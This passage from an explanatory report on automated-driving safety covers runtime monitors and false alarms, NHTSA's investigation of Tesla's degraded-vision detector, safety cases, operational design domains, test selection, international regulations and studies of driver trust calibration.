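Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of the bad condition from 0.1% to 8.7%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.005%. But with more than ten false alarms for every correct one, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents over ten times as much harm when the alarm is right as it causes when the alarm is wrong. Slowing down a little may meet that standard, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not.

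The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the condition occurs. In a town where it holds for one minute in ten, 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A developer who tests a monitor on scenarios, half of them foggy, will therefore see a much higher share of correct alarms than drivers who rarely encounter fog.

Combining two readings can help. If the vehicle acted only when two independent monitors of this quality both raised an alarm, it would detect 90% of the bad minutes, and 90% of its alarms would be right. But two readings from the same camera are not independent. A white wall that looks like fog in one image will probably look like fog in the next.

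The problem is worse for a monitor that predicts individual failures. A false-alarm rate of 5%, as in Liang and colleagues' main test, means three minutes of alarms in every hour of harmless driving. In the two seconds before a failure, VAD's probe raised an alarm 56% of the time. If a policy failed once in 100 hours, this probe would produce about one second of correct alarms and five hours of false ones. The policies in the study fail much more often, but a policy ready for public roads should fail far less.

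A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, at the cost of missing more bad moments or warning later.

### Tesla's detector of degraded vision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, chief executive Elon Musk argued that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse. With this change, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver.

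A Tesla with FSD engaged was involved in a fatal crash on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million vehicles after receiving reports of four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024).

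By March 2026 the number of crashes had grown to nine, with one death and one injury. On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's replies, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

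Tesla concluded from its analysis that the updated detector, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, because an alert that comes a second earlier affects a crash even if the driver still cannot avoid it. The estimate also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly. The agency did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which vehicles, and it also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

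The nine crashes do not give a failure rate. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, so there may be others. No published figure shows how far drivers travel with FSD engaged in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not show how many of the miles were driven in poor visibility.

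According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that a method called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The agency has since asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the vehicles that have the feature.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. In several, NHTSA asks for the figures needed to judge a monitor: the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions, the alert threshold, and the time between the first loss of visibility and the warning. NHTSA also asks for a list of the conditions the system cannot recognise. Another request concerns changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether they caused the system to miss more real cases.

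The letter also shows that in 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers. It suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer respond to hazards or that they had to intervene. It also asks Tesla to explain an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" and to state whether several public claims are accurate, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

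The public has seen little of what Tesla told NHTSA. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to withhold marked parts of its first reply, and in March 2026 it made a similar request for data on eight incidents. Another reply, from the summer of 2025, has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were fully redacted or were requests for redaction. Tesla's estimate about the three crashes is public only because NHTSA included it in its summary.

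Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the crashes, the driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. When the agency granted the extension on 6 August, it had not decided whether the vehicles have a defect, and the investigation had not led to a recall.

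In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths in crashes where FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's other assistance system, was reportedly engaged. These reports alone do not show that poor visibility contributed to the crashes or that the detector failed.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

A monitor that relies on the same cameras as the policy can fail for the same reason the policy does. Glare can hide both a car and the details that would show something is missing, so an overexposed patch may look like empty road. The Tesla crashes fit this explanation, because FSD lost or missed the vehicle ahead and the detector gave no timely warning. Tesla has not published how the detector works, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

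A monitor with a high overall detection rate can still give no warning of many of the policy's failures. Suppose a vehicle drives through 1,000 stretches of glare. The policy fails in 100 of them, and the monitor misses the glare in 50. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the policy's failures, about five failures occur without a warning. If the strongest glare causes both the policy and the monitor to fail, as many as 50 of the 100 failures may occur without a warning, even though the monitor still detects 95% of the glare.

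Other monitors can have the same weakness. A vision-language model that checks the ODD cannot recognise black ice if the camera image shows only a dark road. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. A probe inside the policy can use only information the policy has extracted from its sensors, so it cannot detect a pedestrian if the policy holds no trace of one. The probe might still react to an unstable plan, but a policy that has missed the pedestrian completely may plan to drive on steadily.

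Information from other sources can reduce this risk. A vehicle can calculate from the time, its position and its heading that the sun is low and straight ahead, even if the camera image looks normal, and a weather service can report fog. Other sensors can also help, though they have weaknesses of their own. Jalopnik argues that radar would have helped in Tesla's case because glare, fog and dust affect radar much less than they affect cameras.

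A developer has to start from the failures to find a shared blind spot, because checking every alarm shows how many were false but misses failures that raised no alarm. Developers can find these failures by collecting crashes, near-crashes and driver takeovers, whether or not the monitor reacted, and replaying the sensor data through the monitor. This requires complete records of what went wrong, which Tesla told NHTSA it did not have.

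## How does a map of conditions become an argument for safety?

A measured failure rate for glare or rain does not by itself show whether a vehicle is safe enough to carry passengers. Developers connect such results to that decision through a safety case, which breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists the topics a safety case must cover and calls for an independent assessor, but sets no pass mark for driving. MISRA, an industry group best known for its programming rules, limited its 2019 guidelines to the safety case that car makers need for electronic faults. Its 2024 *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* starts from the transport service as a whole and follows the vehicle from development to decommissioning.

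### A left turn in the rain

Suppose a developer wants a robotaxi to make unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. One claim in its safety case might read:

*When it rains, on roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h, the robotaxi collides with an oncoming vehicle in at most one of every million unprotected left turns it makes.*

This claim specifies the manoeuvre, the condition, the place and the limit, so evidence could prove it false. "The robotaxi is safe in the rain" is too vague to disprove.

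The next step is to work out what has to go right. If the robotaxi must travel 12 metres from a standstill to clear the oncoming lane and accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 3.1 seconds. Half a second to respond and a one-second margin bring this to 4.6 seconds. An oncoming car doing 70 km/h covers 89 metres in that time, so the robotaxi has to detect cars at about 90 metres to allow for drivers who speed. The developer then divides the permitted collisions among three sub-claims:

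| Sub-claim | Evidence | Permitted collisions per million turns |
|---|---|---|
| Perception detects oncoming vehicles within 90 metres | Road recordings in rain, with every vehicle labelled by hand | 0.4 |
| The policy turns only into gaps of at least 4.6 seconds | Closed-loop simulations that vary gap, speed and rain, with repeated runs near the failure boundary | 0.4 |
| The robotaxi stops making these turns when rain exceeds 5 millimetres per hour | Comparison of its rain monitor with weather stations, and exposure data | 0.2 |

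The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. The three limits can therefore be added to give the limit in the main claim, even if the failures are not independent, as long as every collision falls under at least one sub-claim.

For the third sub-claim, suppose that 2% of turns in rain would occur in rain above the limit, that the monitor misses 5% of these, and that one in 5,000 of the missed turns ends in a collision. This gives 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.0002, or 0.2 collisions per million turns in rain. Road tests alone could hardly support the other two sub-claims. By the rule of three, showing that the collision rate is below 0.4 per million would take 7.5 million turns in rain without a collision, so the developer needs simulations and enough road tests to check the simulations.

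All this evidence sorts the turns by rainfall, on the assumption that rainfall determines how well the sensors detect oncoming cars. But a lorry on a wet road throws up spray that can hide a car behind it, even in light rain. The rain monitor would still report one millimetre per hour, and the simulator would show light rain without spray. If few of the labelled recordings included lorries, spray would hardly affect the measured detection rate either. The false assumption would undermine all three sub-claims, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. Safety engineers call a fact that undermines a safety argument in this way a defeater. The developer could respond by adding spray to the tests, or by replacing the rainfall limit with a limit based on how far the sensors can actually see.

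Safety cases combine claims that need different kinds of support. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) distinguishes three types of legal requirement. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can provide a table of every test and its result, and should also explain how it compiled the table and how well the tests cover the ODD. A general requirement, such as avoiding every foreseeable and preventable collision, needs an argument about which collisions those are. For a loosely worded requirement, such as driving steadily enough not to confuse others, the manufacturer describes how the system behaves and how it checked this. The paper adds that test results count as evidence only if someone has validated the simulators, sensor models and scenario databases behind them.

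### Known and unknown hazards

A robotaxi that turns in front of a car hidden by spray may have no fault. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes a similar distinction and lists fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the things that can cause danger without a fault.

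ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the left turn, the four areas might contain:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain, in which the robotaxi has passed its tests | Heavy rain, in which tests show that it detects cars too late |
| Unknown | Wet leaves, which nobody has tested but which cause no trouble | Spray from lorries, which nobody has tested |

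Engineers aim to shrink both hazardous areas. For each known hazard, they test how often the system fails, then improve it or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They search for unknown hazards with simulations, expert analysis and long drives on public roads. Discovering the problem with spray would first move it from the unknown hazards to the known ones, so a growing list of known hazards can indicate progress. A shrinking list may mean that the developer has fixed problems or has stopped looking for new ones.

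The areas can change, because a software update can turn a harmless scenario into a hazardous one. To measure their size, a developer has to weight each scenario by its exposure, since one that occurs daily matters more than a thousand that never occur. The developer also has to set a failure rate above which a scenario counts as hazardous.

Critics of safety cases object that nobody can argue about a condition nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate is a partial answer, because it estimates how often such conditions will turn up. If testers drive 10,000 hours and meet 20 kinds of hazard exactly once each, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next hour is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. A fleet that drives 100,000 hours a week would then meet hazards missing from the tests about 200 times a week. The estimate holds only if the later driving resembles the tests in its roads, seasons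 and software. It also doesn't measure how harmful the new hazards are, and it relies on testers noticing the hazards they meet.

Monitoring vehicles in service can reveal dangers that the tests missed, but only after passengers and other road users have been exposed to them. Near-crashes would give an earlier warning than crashes. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, the European Commission tested simple indicators of danger on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the crash could be identified 88% of the time from following distance and 83% of the time from time to collision. Such indicators would help with rear-end dangers, but a robotaxi that fails to detect a car behind spray would not record how close it came to that car.

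### Excluding, restricting or accepting a condition

Once a developer has measured a weakness, it can keep the vehicle out of that condition, limit how or where it drives there, or accept the risk. Suppose it has these figures for all unprotected left turns and wants no more than 0.7 collisions per million:

| Condition | Share of turns | Collisions per million turns in it | Contribution to the total |
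|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Rain up to 5 mm per hour | 9.8% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Heavier rain | 0.2% | 200 | 0.40 |
| Sleet | 0.1% | 30 | 0.03 |
| All | 100% | | 0.96 |

Heavy rain accounts for one turn in 500 but about 42% of the collisions. If the developer excludes it and the monitor misses 5% of it, its contribution falls from 0.40 to 0.02 and the total falls to 0.58. The benefit of excluding a condition therefore depends on how well the vehicle can recognise it. The vehicle also needs a safe way to finish a trip or end it early if heavy rain starts on the way.

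Restricting what the robotaxi may do keeps the service running. Suppose heavy rain cuts the distance at which the robotaxi detects cars from 90 to 64 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 64 metres in the 4.6 seconds a turn takes. On roads with a limit of 30 km/h, the robotaxi could still turn safely in front of a driver exceeding the limit by 20 km/h, the same allowance as before. If the developer permits turns in heavy rain only on such roads, and this cuts the collision rate for those turns to 10 per million, the total, including turns in heavy rain that the monitor misses, falls to 0.60. Other restrictions could lower the robotaxi's own speed or send it to junctions with a green arrow.

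A turn in sleet is 60 times as likely to end in a collision as one on a dry road, but sleet adds only 0.03 to the total, so a developer who looks only at the total might accept it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the problem with an imagined system that must miss no more than one person in 100 million on a railway track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million people with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin at twice the allowed rate. Wiesbrock concludes that such a system must meet the limit for each group separately. The case for weather is less clear, because the same people travel in sun and in sleet, but a separate limit for each condition would keep a developer from accepting a very dangerous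 one merely because it is rare.

### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development, and they may not know how conditions combine. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving it from recordings instead. Each recorded combination of conditions becomes a point in a space with one dimension per condition. The method gives each point a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It combines the values αᵢ of all these functions at a new point x into one score:

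α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If three recorded points give a new one the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.79. The new point belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using held-out recordings, so that only a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%, should fall outside the ODD. They can also mark points as forbidden, and the method then narrows the functions around those points until every forbidden point scores low enough.

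The researchers tested the method on artificial shapes with known boundaries and on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded points. Over 99% of the test points that it placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with a 10% allowance for wrongly excluded points, it recognised only 59% and 46% of the points that belonged, because the recordings left large parts of the true ODD empty. An older approach draws the smallest shape without dents around all the points. This shape wrongly included 55% of the test points in a region that the aircraft system should have avoided. The new method wrongly included 4%, and 0.6% once the researchers had marked forbidden points.

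None of these tests involved driving, which depends on many more conditions. In an artificial test with five dimensions and few recordings, the derived ODD overlapped the true one by at most 3% at a fixed threshold with the method's standard settings. Narrower functions raised the overlap to as much as 59%.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where a system has operated, not where it is safe. If a fleet often drives in low sun and often fails there, the method still includes low sun in its ODD. A developer could use the map of failures to forbid every condition where the failure rate is too high. The method would then exclude those exact points, but might still admit untested conditions between them.

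### How many combinations are enough?

Ten conditions with five values each have 9.8 million combinations. Testers who cannot run them all often use pairwise testing, which covers every pair of values from two different conditions at least once. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test sets all ten conditions and covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are needed.

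Ten conditions take more than 25 tests. If 25 tests covered every pair of values, each pair would occur exactly once, so any two tests could match on at most one condition. Each value would occur in five tests, so each test would match four others on each condition. These groups of four could not overlap, so the 24 other tests would leave room for at most six conditions. A known construction covers ten conditions in at most 45 tests, still a tiny fraction of 9.8 million.

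Those 45 tests can miss failures that require three conditions together, such as light rain, an oncoming lorry and a speeding car behind it. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and 45 tests cover at most 5,400 of them, or 36%. The tests can also miss a failure that lies between the chosen values. InterFuser merged into the path of a car that started more than 5 but less than 10 metres away, so a tester who chose distances of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 metres would have missed this. Finally, testing a pair only once can easily miss a failure that happens only sometimes. If a pair of values causes a collision in 10% of runs, a single test has a 90% chance of missing it.

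Pairwise testing can reveal many failures with relatively few tests. But the share of tests passed doesn't measure how often the model fails in real driving, because the tests include rare and common combinations of conditions about equally often.

### Pass rates and exposure

As with Controller B, the overall result depends on the mix of conditions. In an example from Wiesbrock, the same image-recognition program scores 94% with one tester and 86% with another. The scores differ only because the first tester uses mostly pictures of cats, which the program recognises more reliably, and the second uses mostly pictures of dogs.

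His remedy is to attach probabilities to the ODD. An ontology, a formal list of the things that can occur and their properties, divides all situations into classes, such as rain at night with a pedestrian ahead. Engineers state how common each value of a property is on its own and describe dependencies with simple functions, such as one that reduces the number of pedestrians as rain gets heavier, because listing the probability of every class would take enormous tables. An algorithm then calculates the combined probabilities. Testers can use this model to draw scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, or to reweight tests they have already run.

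The model also allows testers to calculate when they can stop. To estimate a failure rate p to within ±d, they need about

n = (z / d)² × p

tests, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a failure rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.02 percentage points, this is about 96,000. If a condition makes up 1% of driving, measuring the same failure rate in it with the same precision takes 9.6 million tests drawn in proportion to exposure. It is cheaper to test each condition as often as necessary and multiply by the exposures afterwards.

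The result is only as accurate as those exposures. If the model put glare at 1% of encounters when its true share was 5%, it would give Controller B an overall failure rate of 0.06% instead of 0.10%. Wiesbrock wants testers to divide classes until the failure rate within each is uniform, but admits this is hardly possible in practice. He argues that even a rough model is better than none and cites his earlier experiments, in which rough models outperformed combinatorial testing. His detailed example models automatic trains, so it does not show how accurately the method would predict a car's failures.

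Op den Camp and de Gelder suggest estimating exposures from data that vehicles continuously upload. They would then simulate the scenarios and multiply exposure, crash probability and injury severity to estimate the total risk, as Werling and colleagues do. This method answers the objection that pass rates ignore exposure, but only developers or authorities with access to enough recorded driving can use it.

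### What regulators require

In countries with type approval, an authority checks each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards.

A United Nations working party has developed a shared way to assess automated driving, often called the multi-pillar method. It combines simulation, track tests, public road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring after deployment. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, the working party does not supply the tools to carry out the method, such as a way to choose scenarios that cover the ODD.

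On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted global rules based on these elements. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, in The Korea Herald, explains that the forum voted twice, once under each of two international agreements. The first vote adopted UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others. The other adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for such recognition. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

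Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text from the agreement's administrative committee on 28 July, starting a procedure that gives governments six months to object. The working party's secretary expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

The rules rely on a safety case rather than fixed tests, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft, adds that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The safety case must also cover links between conditions in the ODD. A clarification proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would extend this to links between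 individual values of those conditions, such as allowing driving in heavy rain only on roads with a speed limit of 30 km/h.

Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. Japan raised the concern that end-to-end systems' decisions are hard to trace after an accident, and proposed discussing whether these systems need separate requirements. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" and not a final validation of the technology.

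Since 2022, the European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a predefined route between two points or in a car park. The original rules divide scenarios into nominal (ordinary traffic), critical (including heavy rain and low sun shining into cameras) and failure (a component breaks). The manufacturer has to document how it selected all three. The Commission's research centre has published guidance on the tests and the ODD in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025). The Commission amended the rules on 3 March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

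The 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A manufacturer could argue that a vehicle with a good average does not pose unreasonable risk, even if it performs poorly in glare. An authority could reply that glare is a "situation" and ask for a separate comparison with manual driving in glare.

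The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to drive safely and legally. Its safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation, and the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments, which it plans to accept for a year. The update may include chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies and test methods, according to NHTSA's summary on GlobalAutoRegs. For now, NHTSA mostly learns about performance in particular conditions from crash reports and investigations, such as its inquiry into Tesla's cameras in glare and fog.

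| Rules | Must the developer show results by condition? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The safety case must cover the ODD, but no fixed tests determine how finely it divides the results | National type-approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer must document its choice of scenarios, its acceptance criteria and its validation | Type-approval authority or its technical service |
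| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation applies to stated locations and circumstances, but the Act sets no format for the results | Secretary of State for Transport |
| US federal rules | No | Nobody before deployment; NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards |
| California | A manufacturer must name common conditions in which its vehicles cannot drive reliably, such as fog or wet roads, but need not give a failure rate for each | Department of Motor Vehicles, before it grants a permit |
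| Texas | No, the company certifies that its vehicles meet the state's requirements | Department of Motor Vehicles |

### Who chooses the scenarios?

Under all these rules, the developer largely selects its own tests. It knows best where its system is weak, but it also has the most to gain from leaving those weaknesses out of the tests. A developer whose vehicle passes 80 of 100 difficult tests can add 900 easy ones, pass them all, and report a pass rate of 98%.

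Databases from independent sources reduce this freedom. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two European projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, that are linking separate scenario databases so that a user can search them all for a given ODD. SYNERGIES is also developing measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers the ODD, and records that let someone else repeat the search. An authority could then see which relevant scenarios a manufacturer had left out. Wiesbrock proposes that the customer and developer agree on a probabilistic model of the ODD, and that a tester not involved in development draw the tests from it.

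Independent selection has weaknesses too. Developers can train on published scenarios, so a policy may pass because it has memorized them. A general database is also unlikely to include scenarios that expose failures specific to one policy, such as when TFv6 would not drive past a vending machine. Searches like adaptive stress testing find such failures by running the policy thousands of times, which usually only its developer can do. An authority therefore needs both some tests that the developer has never seen and the complete results of the developer's searches, including failures the developer considers fixed.

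Authorities can also repeat some of the manufacturer's tests. If an inspector picks 60 at random and gets the reported result every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the reported results are wrong. However, this would not reveal whether the manufacturer had failed to test a condition, such as the left turn with spray from a lorry.

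## Does showing people the weak conditions give them the right amount of trust?

A safety case can convince an authority that a vehicle is safe enough, but the people in and around the vehicle act on their own beliefs about it. Lee and See (2004) defined trust in automation as the attitude that it will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A person who trusts the car too much may keep reading while it drives into fog that it can't handle, while a person who trusts it too little may grab the wheel just as it is about to brake correctly.

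No single level of trust suits Controller B, the hypothetical controller that fails 21 times as often in sun glare as in clear conditions. A driver who always trusts it moderately will trust it too little in clear conditions and too much in glare. Telling people about the weak conditions is supposed to lower their trust when failures are more likely.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust automation and depends on age, culture and personality. Learned trust comes from knowledge and past experience. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, such as task difficulty or the driver's mood. A list of weak conditions adds to what people have learned, but it helps only if their situational trust drops when one of those conditions occurs.

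People with the same information can still differ widely in their trust. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested 70 students in a simulator that sometimes gave false takeover requests or missed a hazard. They sorted the students into 31 "believers", whose trust tended to grow; 23 "oscillators", whose trust followed the latest event; and 16 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low or fell. The oscillators had the most trust in automation before the test. The researchers based the groups on the trust ratings themselves, so the groups describe these students but do not establish that drivers in general fall into three types.

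### Measuring trust

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving asks people to rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I trust the automation in this situation". Long questionnaires interrupt a drive, so some researchers repeat a single question instead, as Avetisyan and colleagues did every 25 seconds. Behavioural measures record how often people take over and how long they look away from the road. Physiological measures record signs of stress or mental effort, including wider pupils, changes in heart rhythm and peaks in the skin's electrical conductivity.

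These physical signs are hard to interpret. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) had 19 students each complete 16 three-minute drives in a moving simulator. The students' pupils were wider in rain than in sunshine (4.05 compared with 3.82 millimetres), which suggests more stress, but their skin conductivity peaked less often (15.2 compared with 16.5 times), which suggests less. Pupils also widen in dim light, so a darker scene could explain the wider pupils.

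None of these measures alone shows whether trust is calibrated. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly requires comparing people's trust with independent evidence of the system's performance. Assessing reliance, the act of depending on the system, requires the same comparison.

Suppose a system fails in 100 of 1,000 situations, and a driver takes over in 300 of them at random. The driver prevents about 30 failures and intervenes unnecessarily about 270 times. A new display then reduces the takeovers to 100. If the driver still chooses at random, those takeovers prevent only about 10 failures. If the display shows where the system is weak, those takeovers might prevent 80. An experiment that counts only takeovers would produce the same result in both cases.

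### The critical-states experiment

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested whether a few well-chosen examples could teach people more about a policy than watching it drive. They define a critical state as one in which the choice of action matters greatly to the policy. The policies in their experiment learned by reinforcement learning, which also produces a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A state is critical if

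max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and the mean run over all the actions and t is a threshold. On an empty road, the values of steering left, going straight and steering right might be 9, 10 and 8. The best exceeds the average by 1, so the choice hardly matters. If the car ahead has almost stopped, the values might be 10, −50 and −20, and the difference is 30.

The researchers trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway, seen from above. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed on average once every 700 time steps. Policy B trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once every 640. Even after 640,000 time steps of each policy, the expected difference in crashes would barely reach the 95% margin of error. But B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle.

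For each policy, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps, took the most critical tenth of the states, sorted those into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical state from each group. They recruited 60 participants online and divided them into three groups. The first group saw the ten critical states of each policy and what the policy did in them, the second watched each policy drive for a minute, and the third saw each policy's actions in random states. Everyone then rated both policies and said how likely they would be to take control in a set of new states, seven of them critical.

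Participants who had seen the critical states tended to trust A more than B, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were, however, significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. Seeing the critical states therefore helped people tell apart two policies with almost the same crash rate.

However, the same participants were also less likely than people in the other groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues see this as a benefit because the examples built trust as well as calibrating it. But it could be harmful with B, which fails in two of the seven scenes. The main test combined all seven scenes, so it does not show whether people would have taken over in the two where B fails.

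In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, people noticed a bad action more readily than a missing example. Some of the 72 participants saw a set of critical states with a deliberate error. They trusted the policy much less when the set showed it making a wrong move, but their ratings did not fall when the set left out an important situation, although they showed a weak tendency to take control more often. Missing examples are a problem for this method because critical states come from the policy's own estimates. A policy that has never learned to react to pedestrians may not treat a pedestrian as critical, so the set would leave out the scene that people most need to see.

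The highway simulator was simple enough for the researchers to know which policy was better and where it failed, which would have been hard with a commercial car. But the policies could only steer, and they received the exact positions of other cars, so fog and glare could not affect them. Participants answered questions about still scenes, with no time pressure or risk. The experiment can show that examples change people's judgments of a policy, but not that a driver would notice a dangerous scene on the road and take over in time.

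### Trust in rain, after alarms and after errors

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a more realistic experiment, in which 40 drivers used a simulated Level 3 system on a motorway while a tablet offered them online videos. The first drive was in sunshine. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility. During the second drive, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on their performance.

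| | Sunny drive | Rainy drive with drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers per driver | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust and behaviour changed together, as they should, but the drivers may have been responding to the drifting or the threat to their pay as much as to the rain. Sheng and colleagues varied the weather without the drifting or the threat to pay, and found no significant effect on trust (p = 0.26). They report average trust of 3.13 out of 5 in rain and 3.47 in sunshine. With about 150 drives in each kind of weather, a difference that large would normally be significant, so either the averages or the test may contain an error. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a study by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues in which poor visibility also had no significant effect. Drivers may react more to what the car does than to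 conditions that make an error more likely, in which case their trust would drop only after the first mistake.

The alarms in Sheng and colleagues' simulator did affect trust, which averaged 3.51 when an alarm sounded for all four hazards in a drive and 3.18 when none did. A false alarm late in the drive had no consistent effect, with trust falling within ten seconds in 21 of 75 drives and rising in 17. In stretches without hazards, trust rose in 86 drives and fell in 51. There is little evidence to support this rise, because people can't learn much about how a car handles hazards when there are none.

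Ebinger and colleagues also gave each driver a third drive, in which the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by 31% on average when the swerves came early in the drive and by 35% when they came late, but the difference was not significant. In the early group, trust began to rise within ten seconds of the second swerve ending and fully recovered before the end of the drive.

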